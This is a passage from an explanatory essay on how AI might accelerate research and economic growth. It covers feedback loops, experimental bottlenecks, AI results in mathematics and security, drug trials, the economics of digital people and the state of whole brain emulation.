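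These figures are low because they assume that nothing else changes. People whose tasks had been automated would look for other work. If all the workers and machines from the automated third could do the remaining tasks equally well, their output would rise by half, and the total gain would be nearly 80 per cent. The elasticity matters just as much. At 0.75, the gain would be about 3.4-fold even if nobody changed jobs.

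Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation producing ideas that lead to more automation. In a version based on American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060. If people must always do even a few per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

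In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040 as a result. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the divide between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

The Jones and Tonetti model is a poor guide to the AI feedback loop. It treats the automation of goods and ideas as a single process, so research can't be automated before the rest of the economy. Its assumptions about ideas also imply a return to research of one third, compared with 1 in the rough calibration for AI software. The slower version relies on a pace of past automation estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves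 call "heroic". Still, the model shows that feedback between automation and ideas can take decades to become obvious.

### Replacing a slow step or running many at once

Researchers can sometimes avoid a slow step instead of speeding it up. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Biologists used to need laboratory measurements that could take months. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new ways of doing an old task, as when tractors replaced ox-drawn ploughs. The disagreement is about how soon such replacements will arrive for the last and most difficult tasks.

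Another answer is to run slow steps in parallel. If an experiment takes a month, a thousand laboratories can complete a thousand of them in that month. This works well for testing unrelated compounds, but much less well when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

Suppose a project needs twelve experiments in a row, each taking a month and having two possible results, and each result determines what to try next. A laboratory could do six steps at once by running the experiments for every possible result, but this would take 63 experiments instead of 6. The whole project would then take two months and 126 experiments. Finishing it in one month would take 4,095. A researcher who could guess the likely results would skip most of these, so better judgement would help far more than extra laboratories.

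The same difficulty applies to AI research, where a new training method often has to work before anyone can build on it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives this as a reason an intelligence explosion might come later than the simplest models of the loop imply.

### Loops through money, chips and factories

Some bottlenecks are only shortages of equipment, which revenue from better AI can end by paying for more chips and data, and these in turn produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop already operates within single companies, because a company with a better model can sell more and buy more chips whether or not the wider economy grows faster.

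The loops through money add to the core loop. In the rough calibration, the core loop had a strength of 0.56, and the acceleration would be self-sustaining at a total of 1, so the other loops would have to supply 0.44. Training computation has an effect of 6.5 on capabilities in the same calibration, so a company would supply the remaining 0.44 if each extra point on the Epoch index raised its investment in training computation by about 7 per cent (0.44 / 6.5 ≈ 0.07).

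That seems possible, since Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But some of this growth probably comes from customers finding new uses for existing models. The companies also spend mostly investors' money, and what investors expect may matter more than what a new model can do. The calculation also assumes that chips do not become more expensive as demand rises. Spending on AI cannot grow much faster than the economy forever, and local opposition can stop construction. It led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

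Outside the AI companies, the loop has hardly begun. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. This could mean that the acceleration is narrow, but firms also take years to adopt new technology.

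Research fields can also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software leads, through software research, to a further 0.7 per cent. On its own, that loop fades. If the original improvement also leads to chips that are 0.4 per cent better, and better chips help research as much as better software does, the combined gain is 1.1 per cent, more than the original 1 per cent, and growth accelerates.

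In Davidson and colleagues' model, higher output also funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years with full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's model also allows explosive growth once machines can do every task, so the two sets of results differ mainly over how soon that happens and how much software research can achieve before then.

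Physical production could also become a loop. *The Industrial Explosion* extends Forethought's slower loops, which run through chips, to factories in general. In the first stage it describes, AI directs human workers well enough to raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories can build copies of themselves about once a year. In the third, very small machines can build almost any structure.

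AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar speed using American government tables of what each industry buys from every other. It estimates that, with automated labour, physical output would double about every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years if that pace held. However, the tables describe the economy at its present size, so they cannot show shortages of ore, building sites or permits that would appear only in a much larger one.

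These loops do not need artificial researchers to keep finding better ideas. Trammell and Korinek review the economic literature and conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this growth but might not cause it by itself. For science, more factories would mean more laboratory robots, instruments and computers, which would remove many of the shortages that hold up experiments but would not make cells grow faster.

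### Fields where computers can check the answers

Mathematics ought to be among the first fields to speed up, because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. Evidence of a speedup was weak until the summer of 2026. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records for changes in the pace of discovery. Mathematicians had used AI that year to solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which AI helped find a counterexample. New papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the count does not measure their value.

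The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026), on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a computer could check. People have to check the others by reading them.

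On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge found it with Claude, and says in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach until the model got far ahead of him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, ran his own computer checks for *Alpöge/Claude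 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and also confirmed a shorter version from 25 November, with 76,000 lines.

In these cases, the computer removed one of the slowest steps in mathematics, finding people able and willing to check a long proof. People still need time to understand the result. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would answer 99 per cent of mathematicians' current questions by the end of the year and that people would understand few of the answers. METR quotes this as an extreme view. Other sciences use mathematics that somebody understands well enough to apply, so a large number of proofs that nobody understands may help them little.

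The change is sharper in computer security. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 36 security flaws by late June 2026, compared with 9 in all of 2025. The developers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 39 by early August, compared with 6. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about two and a half times its 2025 rate.

The number of important discoveries did not rise in proportion to the total. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws that showed signs of AI involvement were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR cites, counted 45 per cent more new flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, but only 10 per cent more that attackers had exploited. That gap may narrow, since attackers sometimes take months or years to exploit a flaw.

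Algorithms don't clearly fit the idea that easily checked fields speed up first. METR tracked seven public measures of progress in algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any, although a computer can check most of the improvements in seconds or hours. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale since 2013. One change to its code, made in July 2026 with credit to a language model, made it 0.6 per cent faster. The best proven limit on the work needed to multiply very large matrices has barely moved since 1990, and humans proved every improvement.

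METR found this surprising, because in January 2026 one research team had set new records on all five optimisation problems it tried, using a simple model and very little computing. METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent much more money looking for security flaws, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in free use of its model for this. AI may also be worse at some kinds of problem, or the data may be too poor to show a change.

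The remaining explanation is secrecy. AI companies profit from better algorithms and may not publish the ones they find. Anthropic also limited the help that its public model Claude Fable 5 gives with developing leading AI models. If a few companies keep the best algorithmic discoveries to themselves, their research speeds up while everyone else's continues as before. METR's data cannot test this explanation because they contain only public discoveries.

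AI can also make discoveries with less expert help than one might expect. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the company's Mythos Preview model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. METR points out that such discoveries can still depend on less visible expertise in choosing the problem, training the model or checking the answer. Other sciences may have more trouble with these steps.

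### Laboratories and patients

Experimental scientists have to wait for their experiments to produce results. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

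For somebody who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours leaves time for at most about 1.2 times as much work. This may be too high, since people can overestimate such savings, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. The answers about the backlog are also impressions, but they are consistent with this arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory used to have 20 ideas a year and test 10. If AI doubles the number of ideas but the laboratory can test only 12, the backlog grows by 28 ideas a year instead of 10, and results rise by a fifth.

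A longer list is still useful, because the laboratory can choose the best 12 ideas out of 40 instead of the best 10 out of 20. How much this helps depends on whether people or AI can tell which ideas are best before testing them. In 2024, Musslick and colleagues reported that machine learning had proposed more than 2.2 million new materials, far more than chemists could make and measure one by one.

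Automated laboratories try to speed up the testing itself. According to Musslick and colleagues, a robot scientist called Adam, which studied what yeast genes do, was the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. Adam worked in a closed loop, in which software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Taking people out of data collection can also remove their biases. When researchers automated experiments on newborn chicks, they refuted earlier evidence that the chicks could learn statistical patterns.

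A robot can work 168 hours a week to a person's 40, so it could run about four times as many experiments, and several robots could run more. But it can't speed up a culture that takes two days to grow. Somebody also has to decide what the robot may vary. Musslick and colleagues found that automated methods for designing experiments mostly searched among options that people had defined in advance, whereas new lines of research often begin with a manipulation nobody has tried. In some simulations, choosing experiments at random worked better than using a theory to choose them. Theory-guided methods can fail when the theory is wrong, which is likely at the edge of what scientists know.

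Some tests in people take even longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026) that on 9 September it gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

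Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and eight to test it in people. An AI that found drugs instantly would bring them to patients only 1.5 times as fast, and no number of artificial researchers could find out in a week what a year's treatment does to a patient's lungs. AI could still increase the number of new drugs by better predicting which candidates will work. If one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved, raising that to two in ten would double the number of medicines from the same trials, though each would still take eight years to test.

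## What copying and speeding up human minds would add

A year-long treatment takes a year no matter how many researchers there are, but research also involves a great deal of thinking, and more researchers could do more of it. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky asks what would follow if digital people existed. He mostly assumes that they are just like us, conscious and with human rights, except that they run on computers and live in virtual surroundings. Much of his essay draws on *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson tried to predict in detail how a society of simulated people would work. Karnofsky finds the book overly specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much, but he thinks it shows how radical the technology could be.

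### Copies, speed and timing

Digital people are software, so a computer could copy them instantly and exactly, as the Duplicator does. A university that wanted more mathematicians could copy its best one, with everything she knows, instead of taking years to train new ones.

A fast enough computer could also run a digital person faster than real time. Karnofsky, citing Hanson, suggests speeds thousands or perhaps millions of times higher than ours. At 100 times normal speed, a digital person would live through a century in one year and could do the reading for a six-year doctorate in about three weeks.

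A hundred copies at normal speed and one copy at 100 times normal speed need about the same amount of computation and work the same total number of hours, but they may not make the same progress. If λ in the research equation is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because they often duplicate each other's work. A research community sped up 100 times does a century of research in a year, with no more duplication than a community of the same size at normal speed. It therefore progresses 100 times as fast at first, though the gain shrinks as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

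Higher speed helps only with work that doesn't wait for anything outside the computer. A researcher running at 100 times normal speed would experience a two-day cell culture as a 200-day wait, and an hour's wait for a human colleague's email as about four days. The researcher could pause in the meantime, or run slowly to save money.

Changing speed would also help teams coordinate. If a project needs ten parts from ten teams, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten parts arrive on time is about one in three. A manager of digital people could speed up the late teams and slow down the early ones so that all the parts arrived together. Karnofsky takes this point from Hanson too, and thinks it would make more complex and fragile plans workable.

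A digital person stuck on a problem could also make hundreds of temporary copies of themselves, have each try a different approach, then keep the one that did best and make many copies of it. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life, run very slowly so that it needed little computing power. This only works if somebody can tell which copy did best, which is easy when the task is a proof that a computer can check but hard when it is choosing a research programme that will take years to produce results.

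Extra attempts also bring diminishing gains. If the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above.

### How many would fit on the world's chips

The number of digital people depends on how much computation each one needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

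He gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, which made anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s seem plausible to him. Another method starts from a part of the brain whose work software can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He trusted this less, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain. For an upper bound, he compared the brain's energy supply with the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information.

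Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the brain's tasks, with less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. Simulating a particular person's brain in detail might take more than the minimum needed to do the same tasks.

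The supply of computation is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so 20 million could do about 4 × 10^22. If simulating a brain at normal speed takes 10^15 operations per second, these chips could run about 40 million simulated researchers at normal speed, or 400,000 at 100 times normal speed.

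We can estimate the cost of computing from OpenAI's spending. According to media reports, the company spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, when its capacity rose from about 400,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million. If its capacity averaged about a million, each H100 equivalent cost roughly $1.80 an hour.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Researchers at normal speed | Researchers at 100 times normal speed | Computing cost for an hour of one researcher's thinking |
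|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 billion | 40 million | 1 cent |
| 10^15 | 40 million | 400,000 | 90 cents |
| 10^17 | 400,000 | 4,000 | $90 |
| 10^21 | 40 | none | $900,000 |

The number of researchers varies by a factor of 10,000 across the range Carlsmith found plausible. Uncertainty about the chips matters much less. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, which would cut each figure by 20 to 40 per cent. Doing the arithmetic at 16-bit precision would halve each figure.

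The stock has also grown since. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold over a year. If that pace held, the world would have about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the biggest data centres, including some still under construction, equal about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed stock, which implies a total of about 44 million. Either figure would more than double every number of researchers in the table.

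Suppose ten million people are researchers today. With λ = 1, either 40 million simulated researchers at normal speed or 400,000 at 100 times normal speed would make progress four times as fast as those people do. With λ = 0.5, the 40 million would make progress only twice as fast, but the 400,000 would at first make progress 20 times as fast. These are upper limits, because they assume the simulations use every AI chip in the world and ignore the time experiments take.

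### When memory is the limit

Carlsmith warns that factors other than operations per second often limit brain models. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strengths of all its connections. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step.

An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in its fast memory, so it would take 125,000 of them to store a brain that needed 10,000 terabytes, and 20 million H100s could hold only 160 different brains. But the 125,000 chips holding one brain could do about 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second, enough to run 250,000 copies at 10^15 each. Copies of the same person could in principle share one stored set of connections, with each copy storing only what had changed since it was made. Companies already do something similar when they serve many users at once from one stored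 language model.

The world's chips might then run 40 million researchers who were all copies of the same 160 people. This estimate is very rough, since newer chips have more memory and a good simulation might need far less memory than Izhikevich's. But a shortage of memory would limit the number of different people simulated much more than the number of copies.

### Running costs and wages

Suppose a human researcher costs an employer $100 an hour. If simulating a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a digital researcher would cost about a hundredth as much. The two would cost the same at about 10^17 FLOP/s, and above that, copying would make sense only for exceptional people or urgent work. At 10^21 FLOP/s, far above the range Carlsmith found plausible, digital researchers would be too expensive to hire.

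The table also counts only the time a digital person spends thinking about work. Someone who slept and rested as much as the original, and worked 40 of every 168 hours, would cost about four times as much per working hour. An employer could avoid this by starting a fresh copy of a well-rested person for each task, but that copy would not remember the earlier tasks, so this approach suits short, self-contained jobs better than long research projects.

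Computing costs might not stay high. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and at that rate computing costs would fall tenfold in about nine years. Digital people could speed this up by designing better chips. Hanson expected competition among copies to push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them, since another copy would always be willing to work for slightly more than that. Human researchers doing the same work would face the same competition.

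Digital people doing AI research would also need the same chips as their experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, and that it split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the research half could run about 1.7 million simulated researchers, but that would leave none of it for experiments.

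If OpenAI split its research chips evenly between running simulated researchers and running experiments, it would have about 860,000 simulated researchers, each with half a chip for experiments. If 3,000 people now share all the research chips, each has about 290, or nearly 600 times as much. The simulated researchers could plan each experiment far more carefully, but it is unclear whether that would make up for running so few. Whitfill and Wu studied the underlying question of how well thinking can substitute for computing, which remains unsettled. A sensible company would probably run far fewer simulated researchers than it could.

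### What other artificial researchers would lack

Most of these advantages don't require simulating a person. A company can copy any AI model, run it faster on more chips, and start and stop copies as needed. Karpathy's agent already made many attempts and kept the best. A digital person would have to offer something else to be worth building.

One such advantage is a full set of the mental skills that science needs. People produced all the science we had before AI, so copies of a good research team would know how to choose a problem, notice an odd result, judge a colleague's argument and learn an unfamiliar field. An AI designed in some other way might lack a skill that nobody had realised was essential, and that gap could hold back all research, however many copies there were. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, copies of a robot all run out of apples at the same height, whereas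 copies of a person could go on picking from the higher branches.

This guarantee applies more to teams than to individuals, since few scientists can do everything their laboratory does. It also becomes less valuable as other AI improves. By late 2026, AI could already do much of the work in mathematics and programming, so digital people would mainly add the skills that AI still lacked.

Digital people would lack bodies, so they might be poor substitutes for people in jobs that need physical skill or meeting someone in person. Karnofsky thinks this matters little for growth, because digital people could still make more computers, which could then run more digital people. They could design chips entirely on a computer and direct robots to mine the metal, run the factories and make solar panels to power the computers. This depends on having good robots, which creating digital people would not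 by itself provide. Until such robots existed, digital people would need humans to carry out all their laboratory experiments.

The other advantage is that people understand human motives. Good needed his ultraintelligent machine to be docile, and nobody could be sure of that in advance. An employer could copy someone whose behavior had been observed for decades. That person could also predict her copies well, since each would begin in her own state of mind. Karnofsky suggests that copies might cooperate because they share the original's goal, are paid, or regard themselves and the original as the same person.

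Simulated researchers would have familiar human motives, but these include ambition and resentment. Even a person who has always been trustworthy has never had a thousand copies of herself or lived a century in a year, so her past behaviour is weak evidence of how either would change her. An employer could limit these changes by going back to a saved copy every few weeks, but would lose whatever the later copies had learned.

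Digital people might also object to being temporary. Karnofsky warns that whoever controlled their virtual environment would have almost unlimited power over them, and that without legal protection people might copy them, experiment on them and force them to work. Keeping copies running after they retire need not cost much. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s at normal speed, running a retired copy at a thousandth of that speed would cost about $8 a year.

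### Experiments on people

Digital people could also make social science much easier. To find out whether meditation helps people, researchers now compare people who meditate with people who don't, but the groups differ in many other ways. Randomly assigning people to meditate solves this, but it requires many participants because individuals vary so much. With digital people, someone could compare a copy of herself that meditated for several years, perhaps run at high speed, with a copy that did not.

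Suppose the effect of meditation is a fifth as large as the standard deviation between people. An ordinary trial would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If each person instead had one copy that meditated and one that didn't, and the difference between the two varied from person to person by only 0.3 standard deviations, about 20 people would be enough.

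Researchers could also run experiments that are impossible today. They could pay people in New York to make copies of themselves that moved to Chicago, and a copy that regretted the move could choose to replace itself with a new copy of the person who stayed in New York. People could test their own prejudices by having copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent races or genders. A research manager could run the same team twice with different working methods and see which method led to more discoveries.

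An experiment on copies of one person shows only how that person responds, so researchers would still need a variety of people. The results would apply to biological people only if the simulation got the relevant biology right. A simulation could be good enough to do mathematics and still model sleep, hormones or addiction wrongly. Social life among people who can copy themselves might also differ from ours in ways that comparing copies would not reveal.

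### Blind spots

Copies of one researcher share her mistakes. Suppose nobody who holds a certain false belief can solve a problem, and each researcher independently has a one in two chance of holding it. The chance that ten different researchers all hold it is about one in a thousand, but for copies of one researcher it is one in two, whether there are ten copies or a million. Copying the best researcher in a field could therefore produce fast progress at first, but very little once her way of thinking stopped working.

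Karnofsky imagines copies of the same person acquiring different expertise and life experiences, then comparing the opinions they had formed. At 100 times normal speed, one copy could study physics for a few weeks of calendar time while another studied statistics, and each might notice what the other had missed. This would work best on blind spots that come from training, because copies would probably keep the original's temperament, including any dislike of messy data or overconfidence in elegant theories.

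Copying many different scientists would be a better remedy, and there are plenty of scientists to copy. But if memory is the limit, a hundred copies of one scientist might need little more of it than one copy, while a hundred different scientists would need a hundred times as much. An employer trying to save money would be tempted to rely too heavily on copies of a few people.

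## Emulating a human brain

All these uses of copies assume that somebody can make the first digital person. The most direct method is brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain from measurements of it. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating a whole human brain in 2008, when the idea was still almost entirely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) revisits the subject and estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

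*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A program that fetches the time from the internet will agree with a working mechanical clock, but only a model of the gears will show how the clock's time changes when a gear is bent. Research keeps presenting people with situations for which there is no recorded behavior to copy, so reproducing a researcher would require emulation.

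### Preserving and imaging the tissue

The usual way to image a brain in enough detail is with an electron microscope, which can show synapses, the contacts between neurons. Technicians preserve the dead brain's structure with chemicals, cut the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph each one. The resulting grey images show the shape of every cell but very little of its chemistry, and they don't show most of the proteins that determine how strongly a neuron responds to a signal.

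Expansion microscopy avoids some of these problems. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, then swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size so that they can see synapses with an ordinary light microscope. They can then mark particular proteins with fluorescent dyes.

The difficulty is the size of a human brain. One team needed 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex this way. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it would take one such microscope about 900,000 years. A different design already collects data 56 times as fast, but its images aren't yet sharp enough to trace every neuron. If somebody made them sharp enough without slowing the microscope down, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost about $3 billion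 to $4 billion.

The scan also has to be right the first time, because it destroys the brain. If a protein that nobody stained for turned out to matter, researchers would have no tissue left to test for it.

### Tracing the wiring

Software then follows each neuron from picture to picture and finds its synapses. This produces a wiring map, or connectome, showing which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two, and people have to correct these errors by hand.

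According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), correcting the tracing of one fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron has far more branches and can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million people a year. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts the work about eightyfold, but it would still take 17,500 people a year. The research organisation E11 Bio tries to make the errors rarer by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, like a coloured barcode, so that software can recognise the same cell on both sides of a gap.

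The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a mouse map would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that a map costing roughly $1 billion would require a price of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough, though later in the same essay he puts the first map at "low hundreds of millions". He multiplies by a thousand to estimate about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. All his figures assume that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading.

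### Recording activity

Researchers map a brain's wiring after death, so they must record its activity first. Electrodes can detect single electrical spikes, but only from a few thousand neurons at a time. Researchers can also genetically alter neurons to glow when active, and film them. They have filmed up to a million mouse neurons at once this way, but took only two pictures a second, and some neurons fire 50 times a second or more.

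Schons's goal is 200 readings per neuron per second, or 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. The million-neuron recording produced 2 million a second, about 1/7,000 of the goal for a mouse. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so a microscope can't resolve cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record every neuron in a mouse.

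Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons of any animal at once. But since the 2008 roadmap, the amount of data that researchers can record from neurons each second has grown about a hundredfold, and complete wiring maps now exist for the fly as well as the worm.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | First in 1986, about ten since | About half | Crawling towards an attractive chemical |
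| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way in 2025 | About 80% | Single circuits, such as holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Most of the brain, but mostly without separating single cells | Simplified whole brain that can trigger feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Pieces of cortex |
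| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples in patients | Crude whole-brain test runs |

### Working out what each cell does

Researchers next have to turn the map and the recordings into numbers that describe how each neuron and synapse behaves. A wiring map shows how many synapses connect two cells, but not the strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Even a simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and a detailed one can have millions.

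Modellers adjust these numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. But very different settings can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the settings are right. Experiments that interfere with the brain rule out some of these settings. For example, researchers can genetically alter a neuron so that light switches it on, then watch which other neurons respond.

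A lack of data holds this step back far more than a lack of computing power. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, enough to simulate six worms, yet nobody has a good model of even one. Mice and people are harder still because no recording method can reach most of their neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals, where researchers can measure everything, to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour. They would then apply what they learned to brains for which they have only the structure, though nobody has shown that this works.

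### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm is the longest-running test of what a wiring map can do. The 1986 map took fifteen years to trace by hand and combined sections from five animals. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has got a simulated body to crawl, but it doesn't reproduce the worm's learning or its search for comfortable temperatures. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail, and its body zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Electrical measurements were available to check only five of the individual neurons.

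A map of the connections between neurons doesn't contain enough information to emulate a brain. For example, it might show ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B without showing whether a signal from A makes B more or less active. A third neuron with no connection to B might also release a chemical that drifts to B and changes how it responds to signals from A.

Researchers switched on neurons in worms' heads with light, one after another, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring map predicted, because some travelled outside the synapses. The worms' genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes them.

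A purely statistical approach is also limited by a lack of data. In one study, neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict brain activity about 20 steps (14 seconds) ahead. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. Predicting nine times as far ahead would require about 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

Critics of emulation often cite the worm C. elegans, whose brain activity is hard to record because its neurons move as it bends. The best recordings cover half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. A wiring map alone has not been enough to emulate the worm, but it is still unknown whether a map with good recordings would be.

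Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. If they still behave much alike, much of the wiring may not need to be copied exactly for an emulation to work.

### Simulated flies

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that a brain's wiring can predict much of its activity. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring map to build a model of its brain with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same properties and set each connection's strength in proportion to its number of synapses. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that tasting sugar made a feeding neuron fire at the right rate. Of 164 predictions from the model, 91 per cent matched experiments.

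Most of those predictions concerned feeding and grooming, two of the fly's best understood behaviours. The rest of the simulated brain is silent unless stimulated, unlike a living fly's. Mineault adds that the wiring of a fly's brain varies little between individuals and determines much of the fly's behaviour, whereas learning shapes far more of a mammal's cortex. Success with a fly may therefore be weak evidence that the same approach would work for a person.

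In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and released a video of the simulated fly walking, grooming and eating. Eon's chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

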